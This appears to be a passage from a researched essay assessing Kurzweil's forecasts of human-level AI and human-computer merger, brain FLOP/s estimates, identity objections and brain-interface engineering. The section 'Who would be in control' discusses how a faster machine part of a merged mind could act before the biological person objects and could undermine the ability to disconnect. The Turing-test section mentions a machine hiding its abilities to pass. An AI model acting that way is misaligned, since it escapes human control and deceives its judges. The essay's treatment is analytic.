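# Kurzweil's human-machine merger and the comparison of brains with computers in FLOP/s

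## Kurzweil's forecast and the terms needed to judge it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has forecast since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expects people to begin connecting their brains to such machines in the 2030s and, by 2045, to do most of their thinking on hardware outside the skull, a change he calls the Singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that this will increase human intelligence many millions of times. The 2029 and 2045 dates depend on the falling price of computing and on an estimate of how much computing a brain does, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his argument by a research group that studies AI timelines.

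### Kurzweil and his books

Kurzweil discovered computers in 1960, at the age of twelve, and from 1965 studied at MIT with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. By 1991 he had founded several companies in pattern recognition, music synthesis and speech recognition, as TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* recounts, and he later joined Google. According to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), his forecasts grew out of his work as an inventor. In the 1970s he decided that most inventions fail because they come at the wrong time, even when the engineers can make them work. He began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the hardware that would exist when they went on sale. In the 1980s he used the same models to forecast the more distant future. This is why his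 case for human-level AI starts from the price of computation rather than from psychology or the state of AI research.

Kurzweil makes this argument in four books. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he first gave 2029 as the date when machines would match people; in an earlier book he had said only that this would happen in the first half of the century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has the fullest version of the argument, including his estimate of the brain's computing power and the 2045 date. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) sets out his theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is mainly responsible for language, planning and abstract thought. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) updates the argument and keeps both dates.

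### What he expects by 2029

In his books, Kurzweil forecasts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, without seeing either. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil takes a valid pass to mean that an AI has mastered language and common sense as people have them. He also expects that the machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving any mathematical problem at once would give it away. Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or who should judge it, and these choices greatly affect how hard the test is. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the rules they wrote for it make the test much harder than most versions.

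He has stated the forecast more broadly in interviews. ZME Science quotes him telling the Guardian that "human-level" generally means the ability of the most skilled people in a given domain, and that AI will reach it by 2029 in most respects. He adds that a few skills might take some years longer, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays and producing deep new philosophical insights. In the same answer he defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can do everything any human can do, at a superior level, and says it is coming at the same time. These statements do not fit together perfectly. A machine that fell short only in screenwriting in 2029 would meet the forecast for human-level AI but miss the one for AGI, so anyone scoring the prediction will need to say which version they are using.

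### What he expects by 2045

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function has no defined value. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor for a change that people today cannot see beyond, and he says he does not expect any rate of progress to become infinite.

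Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045 but changed what he predicts will happen then. In the questions and answers he published about *The Singularity Is Near*, the merger of people with their technology is only the precursor to the Singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people cannot follow. He predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. This figure compares one year's output of machines with all of humanity, and does not measure the growth of any one mind. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a later forecast that applies the figure to merged humans, in which people who merge with their machines will raise their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. In his 2024 book, the increase is in the millions and the merger is itself the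 Singularity. The process starts in the 2030s, when people connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud. By the time this happens, he writes, the nonbiological part of the mind will already have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

A second, less obvious slip is that Kurzweil multiplies computing power by millions and then speaks of intelligence growing by the same factor. More computing power need not bring a proportional increase in intelligence. A person with a million times as much computing power might think a million times better, somewhat better, or no better until someone worked out what the extra hardware should compute.

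### Whether he still holds the dates

Kurzweil still held both predictions when last asked about them directly. In 2024 Ira Flatow of Science Friday asked whether they stood. Kurzweil kept 2029, adding that it would probably happen sooner, and said he was sticking with 2045. On the Moonshots podcast, summarised in TeamDay's *Why Ray Kurzweil’s 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing*, he compared his date with Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. He thought 2026 would bring many things resembling AGI but would not convince people. In November 2026 he spoke about merger again, without giving dates. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reports his argument that language placed inside a machine is already a way of "expanding who we are", and that the expansion will be exponential. Fortune also lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces (devices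 that exchange signals between a brain and a computer), so he has a professional interest in the technology his forecast requires.

It is hard to say how much Kurzweil's record should count. He claims that 86 percent of his predictions since the 1990s (147 in all, according to Futurism) were accurate, but he scored them himself, and *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions much lower independent estimates. He can fairly say that opinion has moved towards him. In his 2024 book he cites a 2018 survey in which the combined forecast of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, and he notes that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date of 2029. This shift is some evidence for his date but much weaker evidence for his way of reaching it, because by his own account the forecasters who changed their minds did so after watching language models improve.

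### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Kurzweil and others begin estimating the brain's computing power by counting its parts. A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branches, called dendrites, receive signals from other neurons and combine them on the way to the cell body. When the combined signal pushes the cell's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along an outgoing fibre, the axon, to synapses, the junctions where the neuron influences others. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which most neuroscientists regard as a large part of how the brain learns.

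The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the usual estimate. Kurzweil uses a figure of one hundred trillion for the connections between them, or synapses, which is a little under 1,200 per neuron on average. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so his figure is an extrapolation and is less reliable than the neuron count.

A brain region with more neurons does not always contribute more to intelligence. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain and best known for coordinating movement, holds more than half of the brain's neurons, yet the neocortex plays the larger part in the abilities people usually mean by intelligence. Speed is also a poor guide to how much computing the brain does. Kurzweil puts neural processing at several hundred cycles per second, against several billion for digital chips. If the brain nonetheless does a great deal of computing, it is because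 an enormous number of slow parts work at the same time.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and powers of ten

Computers store most of the numbers used in AI in floating-point form. Like scientific notation, this form uses a few digits and an exponent, so the same format can hold both 0.0000031 and 3,100,000. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

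The artificial neuron that Kurzweil describes in the 2024 book makes a convenient example. It multiplies each input by the strength of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. Take two inputs, 0.5 and 1.0, with connection strengths of 0.8 and 0.3. The computer works out

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3
0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

which makes two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOP. With a threshold of 0.6 the artificial neuron fires. Treat a biological neuron with 1,200 synapses in the same way and each update costs about 2,400 FLOP. Whether one may treat it in that way is a matter of dispute, since a living neuron may do far more with its inputs than add them up.

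FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. It is a rate, like a car's speed, while FLOP without the "/s" is a total, like the distance driven. The numbers are so large that they are easiest to write as powers of ten. 10^6 is a million, 10^9 a billion and 10^12 a trillion, and dividing one power by another means subtracting the exponents. In 1968 Kurzweil used the most powerful computer in New England, an IBM machine running 10^6 instructions per second. By 2005, on his figures, supercomputers had reached 10^14 calculations per second, a hundred million times as many. He put the requirement for matching all the regions of the brain at 10^16, a hundred times the 2005 figure.

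However, "instructions" and "calculations" are not FLOP. Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second (cps), does not specify the type of operation or how many digits it handles. A chip can do many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so the same hardware may have quite different ratings.

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year, and in 2024 he estimated about every sixteen months. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a roughly thousandfold gain takes ten years at the first rate and a little over thirteen at the second.

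A FLOP/s figure for the brain is best read as an estimate of *sufficient computation*, the FLOP/s that would be enough to carry out the brain's tasks with the right software. Neurons do not themselves perform floating-point arithmetic. A computer reaches *hardware parity* when its speed reaches the chosen figure. Parity depends only on the machine and the estimate, so a computer at parity still needs a suitable program to do anything intelligent.

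### Training a model and running it

In current AI, the program comes from training. An artificial neural network often starts with random connection strengths, so its first answers are random too. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds it examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones and slightly adjusts the strengths, until the answers stop improving. The strengths can then stay fixed, and running the model means passing new inputs through it once for each answer.

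Running a model and training it need different measures. Running is measured by the rate, in FLOP/s, that the hardware needs to answer at a useful speed. Training is measured by the total number of operations, called the training compute, and the hardware's rate only determines how long training takes. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, performs 10^22 FLOP. A machine ten times faster could do the same training in under twelve days. Kurzweil's brain estimate is of the rate needed to run an already capable mind, and doesn't cover how much computation it would take to produce that mind.

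### Two separate questions

Kurzweil's forecast raises the questions of whether minds and computers can be joined as he describes, and what would be gained if they were. Joining them would require something to carry very large numbers of signals between living neurons and a machine. The forecast also raises the question of whether a FLOP/s figure for the brain can be used to predict when machines will match it.

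The answers depend on each other less than his presentation suggests. Human-level AI could arrive in 2029 and leave people unchanged, with no implant worth having. It could also arrive that year for reasons that have little to do with the brain's computing power, in which case Kurzweil would be right about the date, but mostly not because of his estimate of that power. The merger does depend on AI, since he expects superhuman AI to help engineer the brain-computer interfaces. If the AI is late, the merger probably will be too.

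## Kurzweil's argument that people will merge with computers

Kurzweil expects machines to overtake people soon after drawing level with them, and he presents merger as the way for people to keep up. AI would then become "an extension of ourselves" and stop being a competitor, as Kurzweil puts it in his 2024 book. He makes the case piecemeal over several books, and the list of principles he gave in 2005 runs to more than thirty items. The part that concerns merger comes down to six claims:

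1. Machines will match people across the full range of mental abilities, by 2029.
2. Computing power will keep growing exponentially, while the capacity of the biological brain stays where it is.
3. The neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of one basic unit, so more units outside the skull would extend a person's thinking.
4. In the 2030s, robots the size of blood cells will link the neocortex to computers.
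5. The non-biological part of each mind will come to do most of the thinking.
6. The mind that results will still be the same person.

The 2005 list does not include the claim that the person survives. Without that claim, Kurzweil's argument would be that machines will replace people, which is not what he means by merger.

### What supports the premises

Kurzweil bases his forecast of machine ability on better hardware and on progress in copying the brain's methods. He argues that people could not simply live alongside machines as equals, because machines can share what they learn. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he observes that someone who learns French cannot download that knowledge to a friend, whereas a machine could share it immediately with billions of others. A machine that learned as well as a person would therefore soon know far more than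 any person.

Kurzweil's evidence that the brain's capacity is "effectively" fixed is partly anatomical. The skull limits the number of connections, and evolution added only about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years. He says "effectively" because he accepts that the brain can rewire itself to some extent. Computing, by contrast, was about 11,200 times cheaper when he finished the 2024 book than in 2005. His claim that it will keep getting cheaper is less secure, because it extrapolates past prices several decades ahead.

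The nanorobots are the least supported part of Kurzweil's argument. He imagines them travelling through the brain's capillaries, detecting when nearby neurons fire, and triggering or suppressing firing. Nobody has built one, and he relies on further miniaturisation and help from superhuman AI.

If the link works, the machine part's growth rate implies that it will come to dominate. In 2005 Kurzweil assumed that the machine intelligence in people's heads would at least double in power each year. An implant with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would then equal the brain after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty. In the 2024 version, the machine part is far larger from the start because people connect to computers in the cloud. Growing from thousands of times the brain's capacity to millions takes about thirteen years at the rate he now assumes, which fits his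 2045 date if people connect in the early 2030s.

Only the claims about machine ability and about the machine part's dominance depend on the brain's FLOP/s. The estimate sets the date when hardware matches the brain and the ratio between the machine and biological parts of a merged mind. It has no bearing on whether computing keeps getting cheaper, how the neocortex works, whether nanorobots are possible or whether the person survives. Even if the brain needed a thousand times more FLOP/s than Kurzweil thinks, the merger would be delayed by only about thirteen years, provided the growth in computing lasted that long.

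### The neocortex as 300 million pattern recognizers

Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex explains why he thinks that adding hardware would extend the mind. He summarized the theory for Brian O'Keefe of Fortune in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013). The neocortex, he said, is a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times, or some 30 billion neurons in total. Each module learns to recognize a pattern, and the modules are arranged in a hierarchy. In reading, for example, low modules might respond to the strokes of a letter, the next level to whole letters, and higher levels to words, phrases and eventually a joke. In his account, all modules run the same algorithm but differ in what they have learned and in their place in the hierarchy, which each person builds from their own thoughts.

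Kurzweil told O'Keefe that this runs counter to the spirit of much neuroscience, in which different regions run different algorithms for different jobs. If the neocortex is uniform, engineers need only copy one kind of module and attach more of them. But if its regions are specialised, adding generic modules would not automatically make anyone better at reasoning or music, and designers would first have to find out what each region does.

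As an example, Kurzweil told O'Keefe that someone doing a complex search might want a billion or ten billion extra pattern recognizers for a few seconds and would borrow them from the cloud, much as a phone sends its harder tasks to remote servers. Ten billion is about 33 times what a person has now, and a millionfold increase would mean 300 trillion. In Kurzweil's theory, a recognizer is useful because of what it has learned and what it connects to, so a newly attached one would contribute nothing until it had been trained. He expects people to download knowledge into the non-biological part instead of spending years learning it. But the downloaded patterns would still have to connect with the ones already in that person's brain, which form a different hierarchy in everyone.

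Kurzweil expects more neocortex to bring a great change mainly because it has done so once before. He told O'Keefe that when *Homo sapiens* evolved, the additional neocortex made language, art and science possible, a "qualitative leap" that came from an increase in quantity. In his 2024 book he adds that more layers would allow thoughts more abstract than people can now imagine.

The growth of the neocortex during human evolution gives some reason to think that more neocortex can help, but it is a single case and does not show how much more would help. Natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to fit each addition to the rest of the brain, and every child grew up with the added tissue in place. An adult who connected to the cloud would be adding capacity to a brain that had finished developing without it. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that brain size is an enabling factor for intelligence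 but not its sole determinant.

### Whether phones have already started the merger

When O'Keefe asked when the average person would have a computer-supplemented brain, Kurzweil said that people already have "brain extenders". His example was a child in Africa with a smartphone, who can reach all of human knowledge with a few keystrokes. He said that people stop learning what their devices can do for them, as they stopped learning long division once they had calculators. He concludes that such tools are part of who we are, and that anyone measuring human intelligence should count them. He regards medical implants as another early step in the merger, including cochlear implants that restore hearing and devices that counteract the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

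These examples show that people readily hand mental work to machines. They are weaker evidence for the merger Kurzweil forecasts, in which one mind runs on both kinds of hardware. A phone's owner has to read the answer, understand it and decide whether to believe it, and Kurzweil complains in the same interview about how long it takes to read a book. He wants the implant because it would remove this slow step, but the step also keeps the phone separate from the person using it. If carrying a phone already counts as merger, then the change he forecasts for the 2030s is a faster connection. If he means something more radical, phone use is little evidence of whether people will want it or survive it.

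### Replacing a brain and copying one

Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He wrote in 2005 that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks, but the pattern they make continues. On this view, a person could survive a complete change of material as long as the pattern continued.

Kurzweil has used existing implants to argue that people could merge with computers gradually. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's brain in a hundred monthly operations, each time swapping a hundredth of the tissue for a device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the tissue would have. After the first operation she wakes up, recognizes her family and goes back to work. She is like a patient with a brain implant today, and nobody thinks that such patients have died. Each later operation changes her no more than the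 first did, so if she survived the first, she should survive the others. After the last operation her brain has no living tissue left, but if none of the operations killed her, she is still alive and now runs entirely on hardware.

Now suppose that the surgeons had scanned her brain at the start and assembled all hundred devices at once in another room. The machine would have her memories and would insist that it was her, but she would still be lying in the scanner. Kurzweil described this puzzle in 2008 with himself as the example. His copy would remember growing up in Queens and would say it had walked into a scanner and woken up in a machine. But he wrote that "old Ray (that's me) still exists", in a brain made of carbon-based cells.

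The copy has her pattern, so if only the pattern matters, there are now two of her. If she alone is the original, something besides the pattern must matter, and the obvious candidate is an unbroken history from each stage to the next. Kurzweil can accept this, since he speaks of the continuity of patterns. But then the download he described in 1999, in which people leave their bodies by having their brains scanned, would produce a successor, and the person scanned would still die in the ordinary way. Gradual merger avoids this problem, so it is the more defensible of his two routes.

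The argument from gradual replacement still has weaknesses. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but taking enough of them does. Likewise, a series of operations that each seem harmless might together be fatal. The patient couldn't tell us if this was happening, because the devices send the same signals as the tissue they replaced. She would report feeling perfectly well even if her experience were fading with each operation. Kurzweil grants that no objective test can determine whether something is conscious. He expects that in practice people will accept machines' claims to be conscious, and he jokes that the machines will get mad if people don't.

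### Enhancement as a threat to the person

The hundred operations don't change the woman's abilities, whereas the merger is supposed to multiply them. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip to improve working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps adding enhancements. She asks at what point the result would no longer be that person. In a passage from her Nautilus article that Fortune quotes, she grants for the sake of argument that chips could replace the conscious parts of a brain without loss. She writes that radical enhancement would still be a risk, because people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

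Schneider's objection is especially difficult for a patternist. If a person is a pattern, then preserving the person means preserving the pattern, and a millionfold expansion leaves very little of it unchanged. A defender of Kurzweil could answer that children become adults with different beliefs, abilities and memories, yet we consider them the same people, so growth alone evidently does not end a person. But a child's brain grows by a modest factor over two decades, and it is hard to say whether the comparison holds for a much larger expansion. Schneider claims only that there may be a limit to how much a person can change and survive, not that she knows where it lies. If there is a limit, nobody would notice a person crossing it, because whoever woke up afterwards would remember the old life and say the procedure had worked.

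Fortune prints Schneider's remarks beside Kurzweil's, though the two are not answering each other. Kurzweil says there that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". In 2005 he likewise defined humanity as the species that seeks to extend its physical and mental reach. This definition explains why he would call the enhanced beings human, but it does not address Schneider's worry about whether a particular woman who signs up for enhancement will still exist to enjoy it.

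### Whether the machine part would be conscious

The American philosopher John Searle raised a different objection when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted, for the sake of argument, all of the book's forecasts about computing power, but denied that they mattered to consciousness. He argued that a computer simulating a brain does not thereby have experiences, just as a perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza. In his view, a machine would need the brain's actual causal powers to produce experiences, and making a computer faster does not bring it any closer to having those powers.

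Searle was relying on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it as intended to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it has only rules for handling symbols and no access to their meaning.

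Kurzweil replied the next month in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of program and notes, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does. He also wrote that a simulated stomach will not digest pizza but a well-designed artificial one would, and that he was proposing the equivalent for the brain, a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of its causal powers. He offered existing treatments for deafness and Parkinson's disease as early examples.

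Searle answered that calling a device "functionally equivalent" to a brain leaves open whether it is conscious. His pocket calculator produces sums as well as he does, or better, but it does not have the conscious thoughts he has while adding. A device might likewise match a brain's outputs and have no experiences. Searle is right about this, and the medical examples do not help Kurzweil much. A cochlear implant takes over work from the inner ear, but the brain still does the hearing. Searle allowed that an artificial brain made of other materials might be conscious. He thought that by appealing to implants Kurzweil had given up his main thesis, that only the computation matters and people are "software, not hardware".

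Searle's objection is strongest against scanning and downloading, where nothing biological remains to have the experiences. It is much weaker against the cloud connection Kurzweil now emphasises. A woman who keeps her living brain and connects it to ten billion pattern recognizers in the cloud is as conscious as before, whether or not the servers experience anything. Even if Searle is right, she has gained a superb tool, though perhaps not the expanded consciousness that Kurzweil promises in the 2024 book.

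Searle's review also challenged the idea of measuring the brain as a computer. He held that people do rather little literal computing, and that a machine computes only relative to someone who interprets its voltages as numbers. He called this distinction fatal to Kurzweil's argument. However, it does not undermine a FLOP/s estimate of how much computation would be sufficient to perform the brain's tasks. Such an estimate requires only that some computer could perform them, which Searle had already granted.

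### Who would own the larger part of a mind

Émile Torres (2026), in the Nation article *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who will own the computers that run digital minds and who will be allowed to join them. Torres expects the answer to be a few very rich people, because they already build bunkers and live behind gates. The article is mostly about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and about uploading whole minds. Torres thinks uploading would dissolve the boundaries between individuals as they came to share memories and personality traits, producing a new species of "digital posthumans".

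The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had put a similar worry about the rich to Kurzweil long before this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answered that unequal access would be nothing new, and he pointed to the exponential growth in how much computing a given sum buys. The spread of smartphones supports him on this point. Torres's prediction that the rich will keep everyone else out depends on a guess about their motives, and companies usually want customers.

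Falling prices don't answer the question of ownership as easily. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the interesting things a phone does happen in the cloud. Companies own the cloud, so a merged person would depend on one of them for most of his or her thinking, however low the monthly charge. The company could raise the price, alter the service or go bankrupt. Losing the service would be more like having a stroke than losing access to a phone, because the person would be cut off from nearly all of his or her mind.

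Kurzweil and Torres disagree more about whether the blurring of individuals would be good than about what would happen. In 2005 Kurzweil listed the ability to join together, become one and separate again among the advantages of machines. He compared this to falling in love, which he thought people managed only briefly and unreliably.

### Who would be in control

Torres also discusses Kurzweil's view of people who choose not to upgrade. The Nation (2026) quotes Kurzweil as saying that they "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", which Torres interprets as a choice between becoming posthuman and dying out. Kurzweil's other statements are gentler. He told O'Keefe that people would choose among a million different enhancements, some very conservative. In 2005 he wrote that superhuman intelligences would appear to unenhanced people as devoted servants, and that looking after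 these people would take only a trivial portion of the new intellectual power. In an imaginary dialogue in the same book, Molly, a woman from 2004, worries that the machines will keep her happy and in the dark. A machine from 2048 assures her that she will be able to understand what it is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to become enhanced.

Kurzweil thinks that people who do connect could not lose control to a separate party, because the machine would be part of them. Future machines, he writes, "will be human, even if they are not biological". This would be reassuring if the biological and machine parts always had the same goals. If their goals differed, the biological part would not lose control merely because it had a millionth of the capacity, since a small part of a system can govern a much larger one, as a driver governs a lorry. But Kurzweil's design adds the new layers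 on top of the neocortex, and in his theory the most abstract thinking happens at the top of the hierarchy. A person's long-term plans would therefore probably form in the machine, while the biological brain supplied the underlying sensations and habits.

The biological part would be at a further disadvantage because it is slower. Kurzweil estimates that a machine built like a brain, even with 2004 circuits, would think at least a million times faster than a brain. If the biological part took half a second to object to a plan, the machine part would already have had the equivalent of nearly six days to act on it.

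Perhaps the most practical safeguard is for the person to keep a way to disconnect. This would work well in the first weeks, when little of importance had moved to the cloud. After ten years, most of the person's memories and skills would be there, along with most of whatever was deciding whether to disconnect.

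## Whether brains can be connected to computers at the scale he needs

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to link the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, carrying signals in both directions. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019) give the fullest engineering proposal for such a link in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. They are sympathetic to the idea. Their paper opens with a quotation from Kurzweil and lists his company, Kurzweil Technologies, among its authors' affiliations. They thought the technology might be ready in 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049, so only their earliest date falls within Kurzweil's 2030s.

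### What the nanorobots would have to do

Martins and colleagues propose putting one robot inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, at the point where the axon begins and most spikes start. A much smaller robot would sit at each synapse. Others, inside the glial cells that support neurons, would help relay data. A molecular factory that nobody has yet built would make all of the robots from diamond-like materials.

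Fitting into the bloodstream is the easiest requirement. The robots meant for neurons would be about 2.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and a capillary is roughly 7 micrometres wide, about the width of a red blood cell. Capillaries in the brain are about 40 micrometres apart, so no neuron is more than two or three cells away from a capillary.

To leave the capillary, a robot has to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed vessel lining that keeps out about 98 percent of small molecules. Doctors can open the barrier temporarily with ultrasound or the drug mannitol. Martins and colleagues also suggest imitating white blood cells, which squeeze between the cells of a vessel wall even though they are 7 to 10 micrometres across. But white blood cells rely on molecules in the wall that help them pass and keep the gap sealed around them, and a diamond robot would need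 the same help.

The robots must then get into position. About a trillion transport robots would each make about ten trips into the neurons, carrying 24 synapse robots at a time. The synapse robots would then crawl along axons and dendrites at no more than a micrometre per second. Martins and colleagues concede that a small percentage might not fit through the narrowest branches, but the problem looks bigger than that, judging by their own figures. Each robot has a volume of half a cubic micrometre, so a cube-shaped one would be about 0.8 micrometres wide. The axons they cite, from the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, average 0.73 micrometres. The robots would have to be long and thin, and avoid blocking the movement of material inside the cell.

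Space inside the skull is also tight. Placing one robot at each of 242 trillion synapses (more than twice Kurzweil's count) would fill about 120 cubic centimetres, or 9 percent of the brain. Martins and colleagues describe this as just within a safe limit of 10 percent. But they also want 30 cubic centimetres of optical fibre in the brain to carry the data, which brings the total to about 11 percent. The design fits comfortably only if one robot can monitor as many as ten synapses, which they think is possible.

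Once in position, each robot would detect spikes with transistors about 15 nanometres wide. The proposal covers sensing in much more detail than stimulation, although stimulation is harder. A sensor only has to register a change in voltage, but to put a thought into someone's head, the robots would have to fire the right neurons in the right order, and nobody knows the order for even a simple thought.

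The robots also need power, which turns into heat. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) uses a rough model to estimate that devices releasing 40 milliwatts inside a mouse's brain would warm it by about 2°C, close to the most it can tolerate for hours. Scaled up by brain weight, that allows a human brain about 110 watts. Martins and colleagues give each synapse robot a computer capable of about 100 million FLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s in total. Marblestone and colleagues cite a very loose estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s on 15 watts. At that efficiency, the robots' computers would use about 3.6 million watts at full speed. Even with one robot for every ten synapses, they could run for only about 0.03 percent of the time without overheating the brain, unless they were far more efficient than the brain.

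The more of the brain's activity the link has to follow, the harder it is to transmit the data. Martins and colleagues estimate that all the synapses in a brain together carry 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second. An undersea cable they cite carries 160 trillion bits per second, so one person would need about 345 such cables. Reporting only whether each neuron fired in each millisecond would take 8.6 × 10^13 bits per second, or about half the capacity of one cable. Neurons are silent most of the time, so compression could reduce this tenfold or more.

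Delay is harder to reduce. A signal takes about 90 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back over the internet, whereas a neuron's spike lasts about one millisecond. A data centre across an ocean could answer questions but would be too slow to take part in the rapid exchanges between neighbouring patches of cortex, so the extra neocortex would have to run on computers fairly close to its owner.

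### Implants in people and in mice

The devices now in human trials are surgical implants. The best known comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, a profile of Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the implant, Vance recounts that Musk shares Kurzweil's hope that people and machines will become one. Neuralink's robot inserts flexible threads carrying about a thousand electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls the hands and arms. Software translates the activity there into commands for a computer, phone or robotic arm.

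In January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants and trials open in four countries, according to *Neuralink*, Tesla Mag's compilation of the company's announcements. By November, the company claimed more than 30 participants. It had also received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant remains experimental.

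The reported results are good, though they come from the company. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits per second on average. Several participants have matched this rate, and one exceeded it in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back after surgery, but Tesla Mag reports that after Neuralink made changes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants.

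Other companies have chosen different hardware. Synchron places its electrodes inside a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but keeps them outside the brain tissue. Paradromics is adapting camera-sensor manufacturing methods to make denser electrode arrays, according to *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021).

These implants can restore a great deal to paralysed people. They are weaker evidence for the merger, because they carry commands out of one small patch of cortex and do not improve anyone's ability to think. A successful pivotal trial would show that the device is safe and useful for patients, but would not test whether a healthy person could think with a computer's help.

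Recent work in mice is closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT has attached tiny electronic devices to immune cells, which can carry them into the brain without surgery. Once injected into a vein, the hybrids can travel on their own to inflamed parts of the brain, according to Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*. MIT News describes the electronics as layers of organic semiconductor between layers of metal. The researchers make them with ordinary chip-making processes, then lift them off the silicon and attach them to the cells. Each hybrid is about 10 micrometres across and is powered by light, according to The Scientist's *Cell-Electronic Hybrid Chips Could Enable Surgery-Free Brain Implants*.

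In the mouse tests, the hybrids crossed the blood-brain barrier and settled in deep, inflamed regions within about 72 hours. Particle.news' *MIT Details 'Circulatronics'* reports that near-infrared light from outside the head powered them, and that the stimulation stayed within about 30 micrometres of the implant. In the mouse cortex, a sphere of that radius contains about ten neurons.

This is an impressive result for Kurzweil's side. A single device travelled through the blood, crossed the barrier, found its target, received power and stimulated neurons, all of which his nanorobots must do. But inflammation guided the hybrids, and a healthy neocortex has no such signal to guide a device to a particular neuron. Stimulating ten cells is also not the same as exchanging data with them. The NIH Common Fund describes the work as promising but still treats its safety and effectiveness in people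 as open questions.

### How long the electrode trend would take

Researchers can record from far more neurons in animals than they could a generation ago, and the rate of improvement gives a rough idea of how much progress is still needed. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) used 56 studies to estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years for five decades. They also forecast recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) concludes that this has largely come true.

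Suppose that an implant has 1,000 electrodes, that each follows one neuron, and that the goal is all 86 billion. The number of doublings required is

86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 86,000,000
log₂(86,000,000) ≈ 26.4

At 7.4 years each, 26.4 doublings take about 195 years, so the link would be complete around 2221.

Later analyses found faster growth. Stevenson has since shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 6 years. Using recordings made after 1990, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for optical imaging, which uses a microscope to record light from neurons that carry a fluorescent dye or protein. The shortest estimate for electrodes, 3.6 years, comes from a model in *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* that allows the growth rate to increase. Stevenson reanalysed the data and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

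| Estimate | Doubling time | Starting point | Time to reach 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 years | 1,000 | 195 years |
| Stevenson's later figure | 6 years | 1,000 | 158 years |
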